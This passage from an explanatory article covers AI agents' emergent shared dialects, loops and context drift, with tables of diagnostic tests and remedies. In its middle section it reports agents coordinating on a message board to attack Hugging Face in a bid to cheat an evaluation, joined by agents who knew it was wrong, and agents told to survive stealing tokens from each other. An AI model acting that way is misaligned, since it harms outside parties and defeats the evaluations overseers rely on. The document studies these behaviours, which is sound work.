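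"Secret language" is also an exaggeration. *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* (Northeastern Global News, 2026) more accurately describes familiar words used in unfamiliar ways. Baronchelli's blog post *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (2026) points out that nobody has shown that the agents invented a new language or deliberately hid their conversations. Emergence also ran each town only once, so "clean null" might be typical of OpenAI's models, or it might just have caught on in that town.

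A larger study makes the second possibility more plausible. *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (Baronchelli et al., 2026) tracked new names through about 2.6 million messages from eight simulated towns, 40 grid worlds and a public social network. Agents coined many names, but few spread. Adoption was associated with how often agents encountered a name, and in the towns and on the social network, shorter names did better. The names that spread across a town within hours mostly referred to tools and proposals. In follow-up experiments, separate groups settled on different names.

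A dialect like this passes the test of settling but not the test of reaching the same place from different starting points. All the groups may tend to create shared terms, but the particular terms depend on what happened in each group. In the bliss conversations, by contrast, separate pairs of Claude copies kept arriving at the same theme.

Saving effort may explain much of the change. In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents handled a simulated emergency in which each had different information and could communicate only a limited amount. They developed new languages unlike English when they could also review each round afterwards and the models were capable enough. The languages had grammatical rules, and new agents could learn them, including some whose models were too weak to create such a language. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) introduces the project, which Elias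 Stengel-Eskin and Simon Kirby led.

The agents in *GlossoGen* had a clear task, so a clear task alone doesn't keep their language readable. SmarterArticles recounts a similar case from 2017, in which Facebook's negotiating agents drifted into repetitive strings of words because the training rewarded good deals but not grammatical English. Facebook's researchers then changed the training to keep the messages humanlike.

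### When the aims change too

A group's aims can also move away from its assigned task. Baronchelli's post summarises an investigation by METR and Redwood, two AI safety organisations, into agents that found a shared message board during evaluations at OpenAI. The agents coordinated projects using words such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "owner", which affected what they did in practice. In one project, they attacked the AI company Hugging Face, hoping this would help them cheat on an evaluation. Some agents recognised that this was outside their task and wrong, but joined because helping the group seemed useful.

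Baronchelli concludes that the shared terms helped the agents organise the attack but didn't cause it. The case shows that other agents' messages can change what an agent works towards, much as a person's messages can. It isn't evidence that agents without a task tend towards attacks, or that they would resume one after an interruption.

What groups aim for also depends on the set-up. In a small experiment described in *The agents, they just want to talk*, snats told five copies of GPT-5.6 to live as long as possible on a limited supply of tokens and to wait for a task, which never came. In one run, the agents raced for the shared supply but later left each other notes and began to cooperate. In another, where they signed their messages in a single shared file, they stole from each other. Each agent also started the second run with fewer tokens, so the signatures may not have caused the stealing.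 And since the prompt told the agents to survive, they were partly following instructions when they competed for tokens.

Testing a single agent can miss effects that arise in groups. In earlier experiments described by Baronchelli, groups of models developed biases that their individual members didn't have, and changing a group's size could strengthen or even reverse a preference.

### Attractor or another kind of failure?

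When an agent keeps repeating itself, researchers can narrow down the cause by rerunning the task from just before the repetition began, changing one thing each time.

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost information | Restate the missing facts | The agent continues correctly |
| Weak planning | Supply a correct plan | The agent continues correctly |
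| Long context | Use an equally long history without mistakes | The agent still fails |
| Self-conditioning | Use an equally long history without mistakes | The agent recovers |
| Attractor | Start from other points, and interrupt the pattern | The agent keeps coming back |

The causes can overlap. An agent might first repeat an action because it has forgotten the result, and later because the history is full of that action. The changes should therefore also be tested together.

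By this standard, Sinha and colleagues have good evidence of self-conditioning, because they supplied both the plan and the facts and held the length constant. Correcting the history restored much of the accuracy, but they didn't test whether the models would then drift back into making errors, so they don't have evidence of an attractor. In the Pokémon runs, Gemini's false beliefs and repeated actions could have come from any of the first four causes. Some loops are just programming faults.

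### Remedies and their costs

Laban et al. and Sinha et al. measured several ways to limit the influence of old text. For comparison, GPT-4o scored 59.1% and GPT-4o-mini scored 50.4% when the facts arrived one turn at a time.

| Remedy | Measured effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Start a new conversation with all the facts | GPT-4o 90.9%, GPT-4o-mini 84.4% (Laban and colleagues) | Someone has to write a complete and correct summary |
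| Restate all the facts at the end | 76.6% and 66.5% | The user must know which turn is the last |
| Restate the facts so far at every turn | 65.3% and 61.8% | Every message gets longer |
| Keep only the most recent turns | Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for clearly longer (Sinha and colleagues) | The agent loses older facts it may need |
| Ask the model to check its earlier answers | Helped Gemma 3 early on, hardly helped Qwen3 | The context fills up sooner, and the check can contain errors |
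| Take a majority vote | Small gain for Gemma 3 12B | As many tokens as step-by-step reasoning, for less benefit |

Restarting had the largest effect, but in this test the summary was complete and correct because it listed every piece of the original instruction. A working agent has to summarise its own progress, and it may record a false belief as a fact. Gemini's Pokémon summaries had this problem, and the error is harder to find once the original text is gone.

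Removing old turns worked well in the adding task because the latest total, if correct, contains everything the model needs. Most projects aren't like this. If an agent deletes the record of a failed repair, it may try the same repair again. It would be safer to delete the failed attempt but keep one line about what failed and why, though neither study tested this.

Detecting exact repetition takes little computation. A program could stop an agent that has sent the same command three times, but it would also stop one that is rightly checking whether a file has arrived. It would also miss the shopping agent that kept rewording its search. Detecting repeated ideas requires embeddings or another model, which adds computation and false alarms. After finding a loop, the program must also break it. In *FOCUS & RePAIR*, changing two tokens near the start of a repetition was often enough, but an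 agent that has spent hours on a bad plan probably needs a larger change.

Outside checks address errors directly and can have a large effect, as the calculation with one retry shows. They take computing time and are possible only where someone can define success in advance. They also give agents a reason to try to pass the check instead of doing the task, as happened with the group that tried to cheat on its evaluation.

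The evidence for mixing models is weaker. Downes (2026), commenting on *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow*, notes that agents used less of their own slang when different models took part. But "cold read" still appeared 1,472 times in Emergence's mixed town, and in Kong and colleagues' experiments, mixed groups did no better than groups of identical copies. Developers who mix models also have to run and test several systems, and one model's mistake can still enter the history that all the others read.
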